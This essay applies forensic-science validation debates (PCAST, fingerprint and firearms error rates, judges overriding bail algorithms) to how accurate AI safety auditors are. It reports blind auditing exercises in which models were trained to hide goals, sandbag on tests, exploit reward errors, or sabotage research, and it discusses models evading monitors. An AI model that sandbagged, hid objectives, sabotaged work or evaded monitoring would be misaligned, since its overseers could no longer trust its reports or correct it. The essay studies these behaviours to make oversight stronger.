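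Examiners had offered several substitutes. The written theory of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners held that two marks have a common origin when they are in "sufficient agreement", which it defined as a likeness so close that a different origin is a "practical impossibility". PCAST objected that this was circular. The FBI Laboratory replied with another circular definition, that practical impossibility is the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement.

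Examiners also appealed to experience. In testimony, a man who had once run the FBI's fingerprint unit put the bureau's error rate at 1 in 11 million, because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. He assumed that every mistake comes to light. In real cases examiners rarely learn the right answer, so they can't count their errors or learn much from them. An AI auditor who points out that no model they cleared has caused a disaster makes the same argument.

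PCAST's standard is stricter than the official note to Rule 702, which lets experts rely on experience if they explain how it leads to their conclusion. PCAST would ask for evidence of how often experts who give such explanations are right.

PCAST also set conditions for the studies. The samples must resemble those in real cases, and neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with may know the answers. Researchers should have no stake in the result, and they must fix the design and analysis in advance and make the data available. More than one group must reach similar conclusions.

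### Fingerprints, firearms and bite marks

FBI scientists and their collaborators published the first suitable study of fingerprint examiners in 2011. They assembled 744 pairs of prints, each with a "latent" print, the kind left at crime scenes, and a clean print from a known person. In 224 pairs the prints came from different people, and the researchers made these pairs difficult by searching a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. Each of 169 examiners then judged about 100 pairs.

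The Miami-Dade police ran the second study and got a much higher error rate, although their pairs should have been easier because they hadn't searched for lookalikes. They thought 35 of the 42 false positives were probably clerical errors but couldn't be certain. PCAST kept them in the count because researchers shouldn't reclassify mistakes in a validation study after seeing the results.

The table gives PCAST's figures for these two studies and for the main firearms studies. It leaves out inconclusive answers.

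| Study | False positives | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, four closed-set studies | 2 of 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |
| Firearms, Miami-Dade, partly open | 4 of 192 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 21 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

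PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper bound because any study covers a limited number of cases and the true rate could reasonably be that high. The upper bound would surprise most jurors. In one online experiment, mock jurors guessed that fingerprint examiners wrongly declare a match about once in 5.5 million comparisons.

The firearms figures show how much a study's design matters. In a closed-set study, the gun that fired each bullet is always among the candidates, so an examiner can get everything right by choosing the closest one. When researchers in Miami-Dade included a few samples with no matching gun, the error rate was about 100 times higher than in closed-set studies. A test of AI auditors would have the same fault if every model in it had a planted flaw and the auditors knew this, because they would only have to report the most suspicious thing they found.

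The Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory with no connection to the police, avoided this problem. It bought 25 new pistols of the same type and gave 218 examiners 15 separate problems each. The samples came from different guns in ten of the 15 problems, but the examiners did not know how many. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives, so the average false positive rate is a poor guide to any one examiner's rate.

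PCAST judged that fingerprint analysis was foundationally valid and that firearms analysis was not yet, even though examiners in the Ames firearms study made fewer errors than those in the Miami-Dade fingerprint study. Its reason was that firearms analysis had only one suitable study, which no journal had published. The fingerprint verdict is still a little generous, because PCAST wrote elsewhere in the report that a reliable method should certainly have a false positive rate below 5%, and the upper bound on that rate from the Miami-Dade study is 5.4%.

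There was no suitable study of bite-mark analysis, and the results of the less suitable studies were discouraging. In a 2010 experiment, researchers used a machine to bite live pigs with copies of human teeth. When the teeth that made a mark were not among the three sets provided for comparison, board-certified examiners still matched the mark to one of those sets 17% of the time.

In another study, 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries. They first had to say whether each photograph showed enough evidence to decide if the injury was a human bite, and they agreed unanimously on only 4. Researchers in Australia found that the most experienced examiners tended to disagree most about whether a mark came from human teeth. PCAST thought bite-mark analysis had little prospect of becoming valid and advised against spending much money on trying to make it so.

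As with the bite-mark photographs, an easy first test for AI auditors is whether they agree. Researchers can have several auditors read the same transcripts separately and compare their conclusions, even before anyone knows whether the auditors are right. Agreement wouldn't prove that they are accurate, but if they disagree about whether a model was scheming, at least some of them must be wrong.

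### What a clean record proves

In PCAST's view, it would be misleading for an auditor with no known errors to report an error rate of zero, for a reason that simple algebra can show.

Let *p* be the auditor's true error rate. If the audits are independent, the chance of getting *n* audits right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

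(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An auditor who passes 20 blind tests without a mistake could therefore still have an error rate as high as about 14%. A single mistake in those 20 tests would raise that upper bound to about 22%. Lowering it to about 1% takes roughly 300 tests without a mistake.

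Even these figures are too favorable to the auditor, because there are two kinds of error to measure. Suppose that 10 of the 20 test systems were dangerous and 10 were safe. The auditor then had only 10 chances to give false reassurance and 10 to raise a false alarm, so even with a perfect score, the upper bound on each error rate is 26%.

The tests also have to be independent. Twenty questions about one model don't count as 20 tests if a single misunderstanding would make the auditor get them all wrong. PCAST rejected many firearms studies partly for this reason. The director of the Defense Department's forensic science center likened their design to a Sudoku, because examiners compared every item in a small set with every other item, so each answer gave clues to the next.

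### What FBI examiners told juries about hair

Experts can also overstate a result, whatever the method's error rate. The best measure of how common this was comes from microscopic hair comparison, in which an examiner judges by eye whether a hair from a crime scene could be the suspect's. In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing old testimony about these comparisons.

By April 2015 the reviewers had looked at 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony helped to incriminate the defendant. According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair*, examiners made erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). At least 35 of the defendants were sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases.

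The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 FBI analysts made errors in their testimony or laboratory reports. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, from the national association of defence lawyers (NACDL), puts the total at 27. On either count, the fault lay with the training and habits of the whole laboratory.

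The errors fell into three groups. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains the first two. Some examiners stated or implied that a hair came from one person and nobody else, although hairs are not distinctive enough for that. Some gave a probability that no data supported. Others cited the number of hairs or cases they had worked on as if this made the match more likely to be right. An auditor who writes "in our experience of more than 50 models" risks making the third error.

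The 96% figure is the share of trials with overstated testimony, and many of the matches may have been correct. In a separate 2002 study, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 hairs that FBI examiners had found indistinguishable from a known person's. Nine of them (11%) came from someone else. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that examiners overstated their evidence much more often than they matched the wrong person. Wrong matches could still do serious harm. Santae Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison after an analyst linked him to a murder through hair in a stocking mask. DNA tests later showed that none of the 13 hairs was his and that one came from a dog.

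A review like this is unusually practical for AI auditing because it doesn't require knowing how dangerous the models really were, or waiting for a catastrophe to find out. Outsiders could compare the conclusions in 100 old audit reports with the evidence cited for them and count how often a conclusion claimed more than the evidence supported. They would sometimes need access to confidential evidence.

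### The Justice Department's objections

The FBI's *Comments on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Report* (2016) agreed that forensic science should meet high standards but disputed much of PCAST's scientific argument. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 chief prosecutors, wrote to President Obama that it had "substantial concern" about the report's logic. PCAST (2017) responded to such comments in an addendum the following January.

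In one dispute, the Justice Department suggested to PCAST that when a second examiner checks the first one's work, their error rates should be multiplied. Two examiners who are each wrong in 1 of 24 cases would then both be wrong in only 1 of 576. Multiplying is valid only if their mistakes are unrelated, and two examiners may well make the same mistake on a difficult print.

PCAST accepted that blind checking would probably help. In the FBI study, five of the six false positives were on pairs that most other examiners got right. But PCAST wanted someone to measure the benefit before examiners claimed it in court. Similarly, when three AI auditors read the same company documents and agree, it is less likely that one of them misread something, but if the documents are wrong, all three will be wrong.

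The Department of Justice replied more fully in January 2021. Its *Justice Department Publishes Statement* rejects three of PCAST's claims: that comparing patterns is part of the science of measurement, that a method is valid only if its studies meet all of PCAST's design criteria, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates. According to a summary by Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, the department argued that there is no single accepted way to validate a method and that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case.

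The argument that an average error rate may not fit a particular examiner is partly right, since five examiners made most of the errors in the Ames study. But the natural response is to test each examiner, which PCAST had also asked for. PCAST had already argued that an imperfect average should still be reported, just as doctors report the error rates of medical tests even though the figures may not fit a particular patient.

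The department has a better case on the design criteria. A study that meets five of PCAST's six conditions still provides some evidence, and a court could reasonably give it some weight. Whether comparing bullets counts as measurement matters much less, because an examiner's claim that a bullet came from a particular gun is true or false either way.

Critics also questioned the department's motives. A commentary from Temple Law School accused it of quoting research on error rates selectively and of trying to weaken court decisions that had limited what firearms examiners could say. The Innocence Project (2021) objected to the department's statement in a February letter. In June, Democracy Forward (2021), acting for the Union of Concerned Scientists, formally asked the department to retract the statement. Defence lawyers and prosecutors both have a stake in this dispute, but PCAST noted a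 particular problem for the department, which is that defendants could use its criticism of a forensic method to challenge their convictions. An AI developer that studies how reliable its own auditors are would have a similar conflict of interest.

### Later criticism of the black-box studies

Statisticians have since attacked the black-box studies from the other side, arguing that they make examiners look too good. Their main complaint is about inconclusive answers. In the Ames study, examiners compared samples from different guns 2,178 times and answered "inconclusive" in 735 of them, about a third. The error rate depends heavily on what one does with these answers:

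- Leaving them out gives 22 errors in 1,443, or 1.5%.
- Counting them as correct gives 22 in 2,178, or 1.0%.
- Counting them as errors gives 757 in 2,178, or 35%.

The last figure is too harsh, because some samples are too poor to judge. But examiners who know they are being tested can avoid mistakes by declining the hard problems, and may give definite answers more readily in a real case, when a detective is waiting. PCAST left inconclusive answers out because a jury usually hears only about definite ones. To show the danger of including them, it imagined a method that gives 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers. Every definite answer from this method is wrong, but someone could report its error rate as 1%.

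AI auditors also decline to answer, as Apollo reportedly did on Claude Opus 4.6's alignment. Declining is often honest, but if auditors ever publish an error rate, they should also publish how often they declined.

Missing answers cause a related problem. Examiners volunteer for these studies, and some return only part of the work or none of it. If they skip the problems they find hardest, the reported error rate will be too low. The statisticians Kori Khan and Alicia Carriquiry calculated in 2023 that a reported error rate of 0.4% could be at least 8.4% after accounting for missing answers.

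The samples may be unrepresentative too. PCAST noted that better examiners are more likely to volunteer, and the Ames study used new pistols of a single type. A later study by researchers at the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, with 173 examiners, found a false positive rate below 1% for both bullets and cartridge cases. This could be counted as the second study that PCAST had wanted for firearms analysis. But Maria Cuellar and three other statisticians reviewed the firearms studies in 2024 and concluded that every one had flaws serious enough to leave the error rate unknown.

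That conclusion seems too strong if it means the studies provide no evidence. The Ames study is good evidence that some examiners make false matches and that examiners as a group do far better than guessing, but it is weak evidence that the false-match rate in real cases is 1.5% rather than, say, 5%.

### What courts and standards bodies did

PCAST left judges to decide which evidence to admit, and most have kept admitting firearms evidence while restricting how examiners describe it. The Justice Department complained in 2021 that several courts had relied on PCAST to impose such restrictions. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that an examiner should not have told a jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The examiner could have said only that the marks were consistent or inconsistent with that gun.

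This compromise keeps useful evidence in the trial and limits overstatement. Its weakness is the phrase "consistent with," which the Academy's committee criticized in 2009. A juror who hears it still doesn't know whether one gun in ten or one in a million would leave such marks.

Standards bodies have moved slowly. PCAST wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, to evaluate forensic methods every year, because NIST has no part in prosecutions. NIST has instead reviewed a few methods one at a time. In 2023 it finished its review of bite-mark analysis and found that the method lacks a sufficient scientific foundation, 14 years after the Academy's committee had raised the problem. AI auditing is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

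### How far this applies to AI auditors

PCAST accepted that experience, without black-box studies, might qualify a surgeon to judge whether another surgeon had acted properly, or a psychiatrist to judge whether a defendant was fit for trial. It demanded these studies of fingerprint examiners because they claim to detect a physical fact, and researchers can count how often two samples look alike by chance.

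Auditors do both kinds of work. The question of whether a model noticed it was being tested, or cheated on a task, has a fairly definite answer. Whether a company's safeguards are adequate is closer to the surgeon's question. But auditors should hesitate to claim the surgeon's exemption, because they rarely find out whether they were right, whereas surgeons see many patients recover or die.

Researchers could run black-box studies on questions that have definite answers. For example, they could train some models to have a hidden goal, mix them with ordinary models and ask auditors to tell them apart. They could also plant a few doctored transcripts in an auditor's normal work. PCAST favoured this kind of secret test for forensic laboratories because people behave differently when they know they are being tested, as AI models also do.

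Testing whole audits would take far too long. METR needed about seven weeks to review part of Anthropic's February report, and at that pace one team would need about 40 years to complete 300 reviews. An auditor who spends ten minutes on each transcript could judge 300 of them in 50 hours. Auditors can therefore measure error rates for small, repeated judgments, but an error rate for the overall conclusion won't be available for a long time. Auditors who publish error rates for the small judgments need to say clearly that these don't cover the overall conclusion.

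A measured rate would also go out of date. Bullets fired this year look much like bullets fired ten years ago, but an auditor who was good at spotting deception in last year's models may miss it in a model that hides its reasoning better. PCAST required examiners to show that the evidence in a case resembled the samples in the studies. For auditors, this would mean stating which models they were tested on and how the model being audited differs from them. Planted flaws are also probably easier to find than natural ones, because someone had to design them and check that they worked.

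No study can measure the error rate of judgments about catastrophe, because a catastrophe may never occur even if the risk was real. Suppose an auditor judges 20 systems very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and none causes one. If the systems were independent and equally risky, this record would still be compatible with a 14% chance of catastrophe from each.

Auditors can still act on judgments that nobody has validated. PCAST noted that detectives may use exploratory methods to find a suspect, while prosecutors need established methods to prove guilt. Likewise, an untested suspicion can be reason enough for an auditor to run more tests or ask the developer for more records. Telling the public that a system is safe to release requires stronger justification, and an auditor who does so on untested judgment should disclose that nobody has measured how often such judgments are right.

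## How accurate experts are when they override a standard measure

Researchers have studied many kinds of experts who disagreed with a formula, and their results help decide how much evidence an auditor should give for departing from an AI system's test results. A short explanation might be enough if overrides usually improved accuracy, but if they usually reduced it, the auditor would need good evidence of being an exception.

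### Clinical and statistical prediction

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. A clinician weighs the facts in their head, while a statistical formula combines them by a fixed rule. Meehl reviewed the roughly 20 studies then available, and in nearly all of them the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

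Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg, it is sensible to ignore the formula. Facts like this are rare, easy to verify and almost conclusive, so an expert who sees one in every third case is probably reacting to details that the formula was right to leave out. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code during a test was close to this kind of evidence, but an auditor's unease about the tone of a model's reasoning is not.

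Later reviews confirmed Meehl's result, though the formula's advantage is modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were 136 studies, and clinicians were more accurate in at most 5% of them. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) also found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate, based on 67 studies of mental health practitioners.

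This evidence applies only partly to AI auditors. These reviews mostly compared a formula with an expert working alone, but an expert who overrides a formula already knows its answer. More importantly, researchers have checked good statistical formulas against outcomes, but not the rules for interpreting AI test scores. If a rule treats a model as safe when it scores below 60% on a hacking test, someone chose that threshold by judgment, so an auditor who departs from the rule is substituting their own judgment for someone else's.

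### Judges who override a bail algorithm

The best evidence on overrides comes from a large American city where an algorithm advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. It scores each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again. The judges' legal task is to release most defendants while keeping both kinds of misconduct low, so their success is unusually easy to define. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

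A judge can reduce misconduct simply by detaining more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

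The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the other judges and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After another judge's defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

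An auditor's years of experience may therefore be little help in deciding whether to trust a departure from the test. It would be more useful to know which fact the test left out and why that fact predicts danger. An auditor who has just read about an alarming incident at another company should also ask whether it is relevant to the model being audited.

### Missing outcomes

Researchers can see whether a released defendant misbehaves, but not whether a detained one would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants, from none to all, would have misbehaved.

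The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, which let Angelova and colleagues narrow this range. Suppose judges who release 70% of similar defendants see 14% of them misbehave, those who release 80% see 16%, and those who release 90% see 18%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% suggests that 20% of the whole group would misbehave. Researchers can then estimate how the algorithm's choices would have turned out, including for people a particular judge detained.

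AI auditing has too few cases for this method, and nobody assigns auditors to models at random. An incident may eventually show that an auditor's reassurance was mistaken. But if an auditor's alarm keeps a model from being released, the public never learns how the model would have behaved, so a mistaken alarm can go unnoticed forever.

A decision can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole officers in Georgia, who could supervise a person more or less closely than a risk score recommended. They used the random assignment of officers to estimate the effect of these decisions, and concluded that closer supervision reduced reoffending, while lighter supervision had no significant effect. Among people whose scores were near a cut-off, police rearrested 55% of those whose officers had chosen closer supervision,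 compared with 62% of those whose officers had followed the score. Judged by those rates alone, the officers would seem to have picked the wrong people to supervise more closely.

Similarly, if an auditor warns about a weak safeguard and the developer fixes it, the warning may look like a false alarm when no incident follows, even though it worked.

### Offender risk scores and debt ratings

Studies of other offender risk scores mostly agree with the bail study. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) used the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode the risk category in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted categories generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. In *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*,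 McCafferty (2017) found the same for young offenders in Ohio.

*Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) describes an exception, a study in which overrides improved prediction, but staff overrode the scores of only 19 people in it. The paper also cites a study of 38,689 offenders in which accuracy fell from 0.740 to 0.456 with overrides, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. That drop is suspiciously large, because staff in the adult studies the paper reviews overrode at most about a sixth of the scores, which could hardly make the whole system worse than guessing. The lower figure may describe only the people whose scores staff changed.

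Some of these overrides may have reflected how harmful another offence would be, rather than how likely it was. In one study that Frechette and Lussier cite, staff overrode the scores of about half of the convicted sex offenders, almost always upward, possibly because they thought another offence would be especially harmful. Auditors should say whether they think harm is more likely than the model's score indicates or would be more severe, because the two claims call for different evidence.

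Credit rating agencies had a financial reason to override their models. Before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled loans and bonds into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices. The safest slice was paid first and usually had the top rating, AAA. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the size of the AAA slice in 916 CDOs with the size that a leading agency's model allowed.

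Griffin and Tang found in a 2009 draft that the agency made the AAA slice larger than its model allowed in 84% of cases, and that on average it added about 12% of the whole deal. The agency added 27 percentage points where the model allowed the least AAA debt (about 43% of the deal) and almost nothing where the model allowed the most. The manager's experience and protections such as insurance didn't explain these adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades.

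One would expect this pattern if the agency was aiming for the slice size that sellers wanted, but the pattern doesn't prove it. A bank that disliked a rating could pay a small fee and go to another agency. AI developers can also choose their auditors, so repeated departures in the developer's favour deserve the same suspicion.

Following the model wouldn't have been enough either, because the agency had also relaxed its rule for turning the model's output into a rating. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next rating down. A reader who checked only the agency's adjustments to the model's output would have missed the relaxed rule.

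### Blind tests of AI auditors

In a blind auditing exercise, one team plants a flaw in an AI system and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential early exercise in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

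This exercise couldn't measure false alarms because it included no innocent models. The UK AI Security Institute did include them in an exercise on sandbagging, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities on some tests, and gave some of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours of work, the auditing team had classified only one model correctly. It had accused all three innocent models and missed one of the sandbaggers.

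The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the 2.5 that coin flips would average. The final scores in a forum summary, also called *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, show that the team caught the sandbagger it had missed before but cleared the one it had caught. Retraining was still useful, because a single worked example restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But it also improved some of the innocent models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. One team and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the exercise shows that strange behaviour can easily mislead an auditor.

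Sheshadri and colleagues tested the effect of access on a larger scale, with an AI model as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The AI auditor could make ten guesses about each model. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did less well, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3% because the auditor followed false leads from it. No tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the models hardest to audit.

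An auditor's list of privileges is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Readers should also know which tools the auditor used and whether those tools have worked on similar models.

The newest exercise is closer to reviewing a developer's research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert carried out 10 small research projects honestly, then redid them aiming for a wrong conclusion, which produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of these records, with 90 minutes for each. They could use AI assistants and run experiments, and they knew that, on average, half of the records they received would be sabotaged.

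The human auditors gave a sabotaged record a higher suspicion rating than an honest one 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The uncertainty range was 37% to 77%, so they may have been no better than chance. They fully identified the planted flaws in only 17% of their opportunities. The best AI auditors seem to have done better, although they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the sabotaged record a higher rating 73% of the time and fully identified 32% of the flaws. Its lead over the human auditors is uncertain because there were only ten projects.

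If the auditors had accused every record they rated at least 54% likely to be sabotaged, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged records and accused 31% of the honest ones. Dividing 0.51 by 0.31 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so an accusation would raise a 5% risk to about 8%. A reviewer who moves from 5% to 30% on judgment alone is claiming to be far more accurate than these auditors were.

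False alarms become a bigger problem when sabotage is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are sabotaged. At the same rates, auditors would correctly flag about 5 of them and wrongly flag about 307 others, so only 1.6% of the flagged records would be sabotaged. The flags could still help decide which records to investigate further, but they would be a poor reason to call a particular researcher or model a saboteur.

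These results may underestimate how accurate professional audits are. The auditors in the last exercise varied in experience and had 90 minutes, whereas METR's reviews take weeks. The auditors also faced an expert who was trying to deceive them, while many flaws in real safety cases are honest mistakes. But a future model might hide sabotage better than a person can.

### How far auditors agree

Auditors can agree with each other and still miss most of what is wrong. For one sabotaged record in the exercise by Shenoy and colleagues, all five auditors at least partly identified the same major flaw, but none found the other two. If they had published a joint report, readers would have been impressed that all five agreed.

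Different auditors can also find different flaws. A single auditor earned, on average, 21.9% of the available credit for identifying flaws, with half credit for partial answers. Combining the best answers from two auditors raised this to 33.9%, and combining those from all of a record's audits, of which there were three to six, raised it to 47.0%. These gains depend on someone being able to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. They strengthen the case for a second auditor, as long as both report what they found before discussing it.

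AI graders agree moderately well when grading the same transcript. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used three models to grade bad behaviour and measured agreement of 0.63 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an earlier comparison by Gautam and colleagues, reliable graders usually differed by no more than one step on a five-step severity scale.

Changing the information given to the questioner can matter more. Slater and colleagues gave an AI questioner examples of how the target model had behaved on a related benchmark. In one pairing, the target's average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10, although the target hadn't changed. A short description of the benchmark, without the examples, produced most of the effect. Auditors who use such tools should publish the information they give the questioner, because two auditors could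 give the same model very different scores without either making a mistake.

### Keeping a log of departures

Most auditors can't yet honestly claim to be accurate when they override a standard test. An auditor who has taken part in blind exercises could write: "I flagged 6 of 12 sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 3 of 10 that had not been sabotaged. Nobody has tested my judgments about catastrophic risk." With so few records, the auditor's true error rates could be quite different.

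Auditors could build a better record by logging each departure as a prediction. The entry would give the date, an event that will clearly happen or not by a deadline, the probability implied by the test results, the auditor's own probability, and who will judge whether the event happened. The auditor should give someone else a copy before the outcome is known, so that no one can delete wrong predictions unnoticed.

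The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how close predicted probabilities come to the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, so 0 is perfect and lower is better.

Here is an invented log with four entries:

| Prediction | Test results | Auditor | Outcome | Squared error, test results | Squared error, auditor |
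|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets past the company's monitor in a new trial | 10% | 60% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| A better harness takes the hacking score over the threshold | 20% | 60% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Users report a serious safeguard failure within 60 days | 30% | 50% | No | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| A second team finds deception in the same transcripts | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | | **0.395** | **0.145** |

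The auditor scored much better than the test results, but four predictions are very weak evidence. If the model had failed to get past the monitor, both would have scored 0.195. The log becomes informative only once it has many entries from several models.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose an auditor believes an event has a 30% chance but writes 10% to please the developer. The expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. Writing 30% would give a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The auditor can still improve the average by logging only easy questions, so someone else should choose some of the questions. Readers should also compare the auditor's accuracy with the test's on the same questions.

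The log needs rules for the problems seen in the bail and parole studies. If a warning might lead the developer to fix a safeguard, the auditor can predict how the unfixed version will perform on a test. If the developer might hold the model back, the auditor can predict something that doesn't depend on its release, such as the result of a longer test.

The judgments that matter most are about catastrophes, which are too rare to provide feedback. Suppose one auditor gives each of 20 systems a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, another gives each a 1% chance, and none occurs. Their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001. Both look nearly perfect, even though one auditor's risk estimate is ten times the other's.

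When an auditor warns of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, the best way to test the warning is to score the steps that lead to it. An auditor who fears that a model will sabotage its developer's research might predict that the model can complete a week-long project alone, that it will sometimes disable logging, and that the company's monitor will miss this. Each prediction can be checked within months. If they keep turning out wrong, the auditor's argument for the larger risk gets weaker.

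This reply works less well for a model that behaves perfectly until it has a chance to do serious harm. An auditor who suspects a model of this and one who trusts it may make identical predictions about the next six months, so the log can't show which of them is right. They would need to find an experiment whose result they predict differently, such as a test of what the model does when there are no signs of monitoring. If they can't find one, the auditor should say that this part of the judgment has no track record and that nobody knows how to give it one.

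## Recording contrary evidence, dissent and sources of bias

When nobody can measure how accurate an auditor's judgment is, readers have to examine how the auditor reached it. They can do this only if the auditor kept a record at the time, including the evidence against the judgment. Credit raters, accountants, drug reviewers and judges already have to keep such records. The rules differ mainly in who may read the records and what those readers can do if they find a bad reason.

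### Credit ratings that differ from the model

In July 2008, examiners from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that rating agencies had adjusted their models' results for mortgage securities without always recording why. The next year, the SEC tightened its record-keeping rule, 17g-2, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2016). When a model is a "substantial component" of the process for rating an asset-backed security, which pays investors from a pool of loans, the agency must record its rationale for any material difference between the model's rating and the final one. It must also record which analysts took part and who approved the rating. The agency must keep these records for three years and promptly give the SEC copies on request, but the rule gives investors no right to see them.

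In examinations for 2024, SEC (2025) staff found at least two agencies that had not kept the record for a particular security. One had not followed its own procedure. The other said that the model had not been a substantial component, but the staff read the file, interviewed the analysts and concluded that it had. An AI auditor could similarly avoid explaining a departure by calling an inconvenient benchmark background. The staff recommended defining "substantial component" in advance, and a reading rule would serve the same purpose in an AI audit.

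Two credit rating agencies have paid penalties over adjustments to ratings of commercial mortgage securities. SEC (2020) found that Kroll let analysts make adjustments that materially changed its ratings, without requiring a method for choosing them or a record of the reasons. Kroll paid $1.25 million over these ratings without admitting or denying the findings. Morningstar paid $1.15 million under a judgment described in the SEC's *Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2022), after its analysts made undisclosed adjustments to its model in 30 deals. According to the SEC complaint, analysts frequently used the adjustments to make the model's stress tests milder, which in some cases let the issuers who had paid for the ratings pay investors less interest.

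Morningstar replied that it had followed the rules and that the SEC was trying to regulate the substance of its methods, which the law forbids. This limit seriously weakens the scheme, because SEC staff can check that a reason is on file but can't object to a bad one. The cases therefore show that examiners can catch missing records, but they don't show that keeping records has made ratings more accurate.

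### Evidence against the auditor's own conclusion

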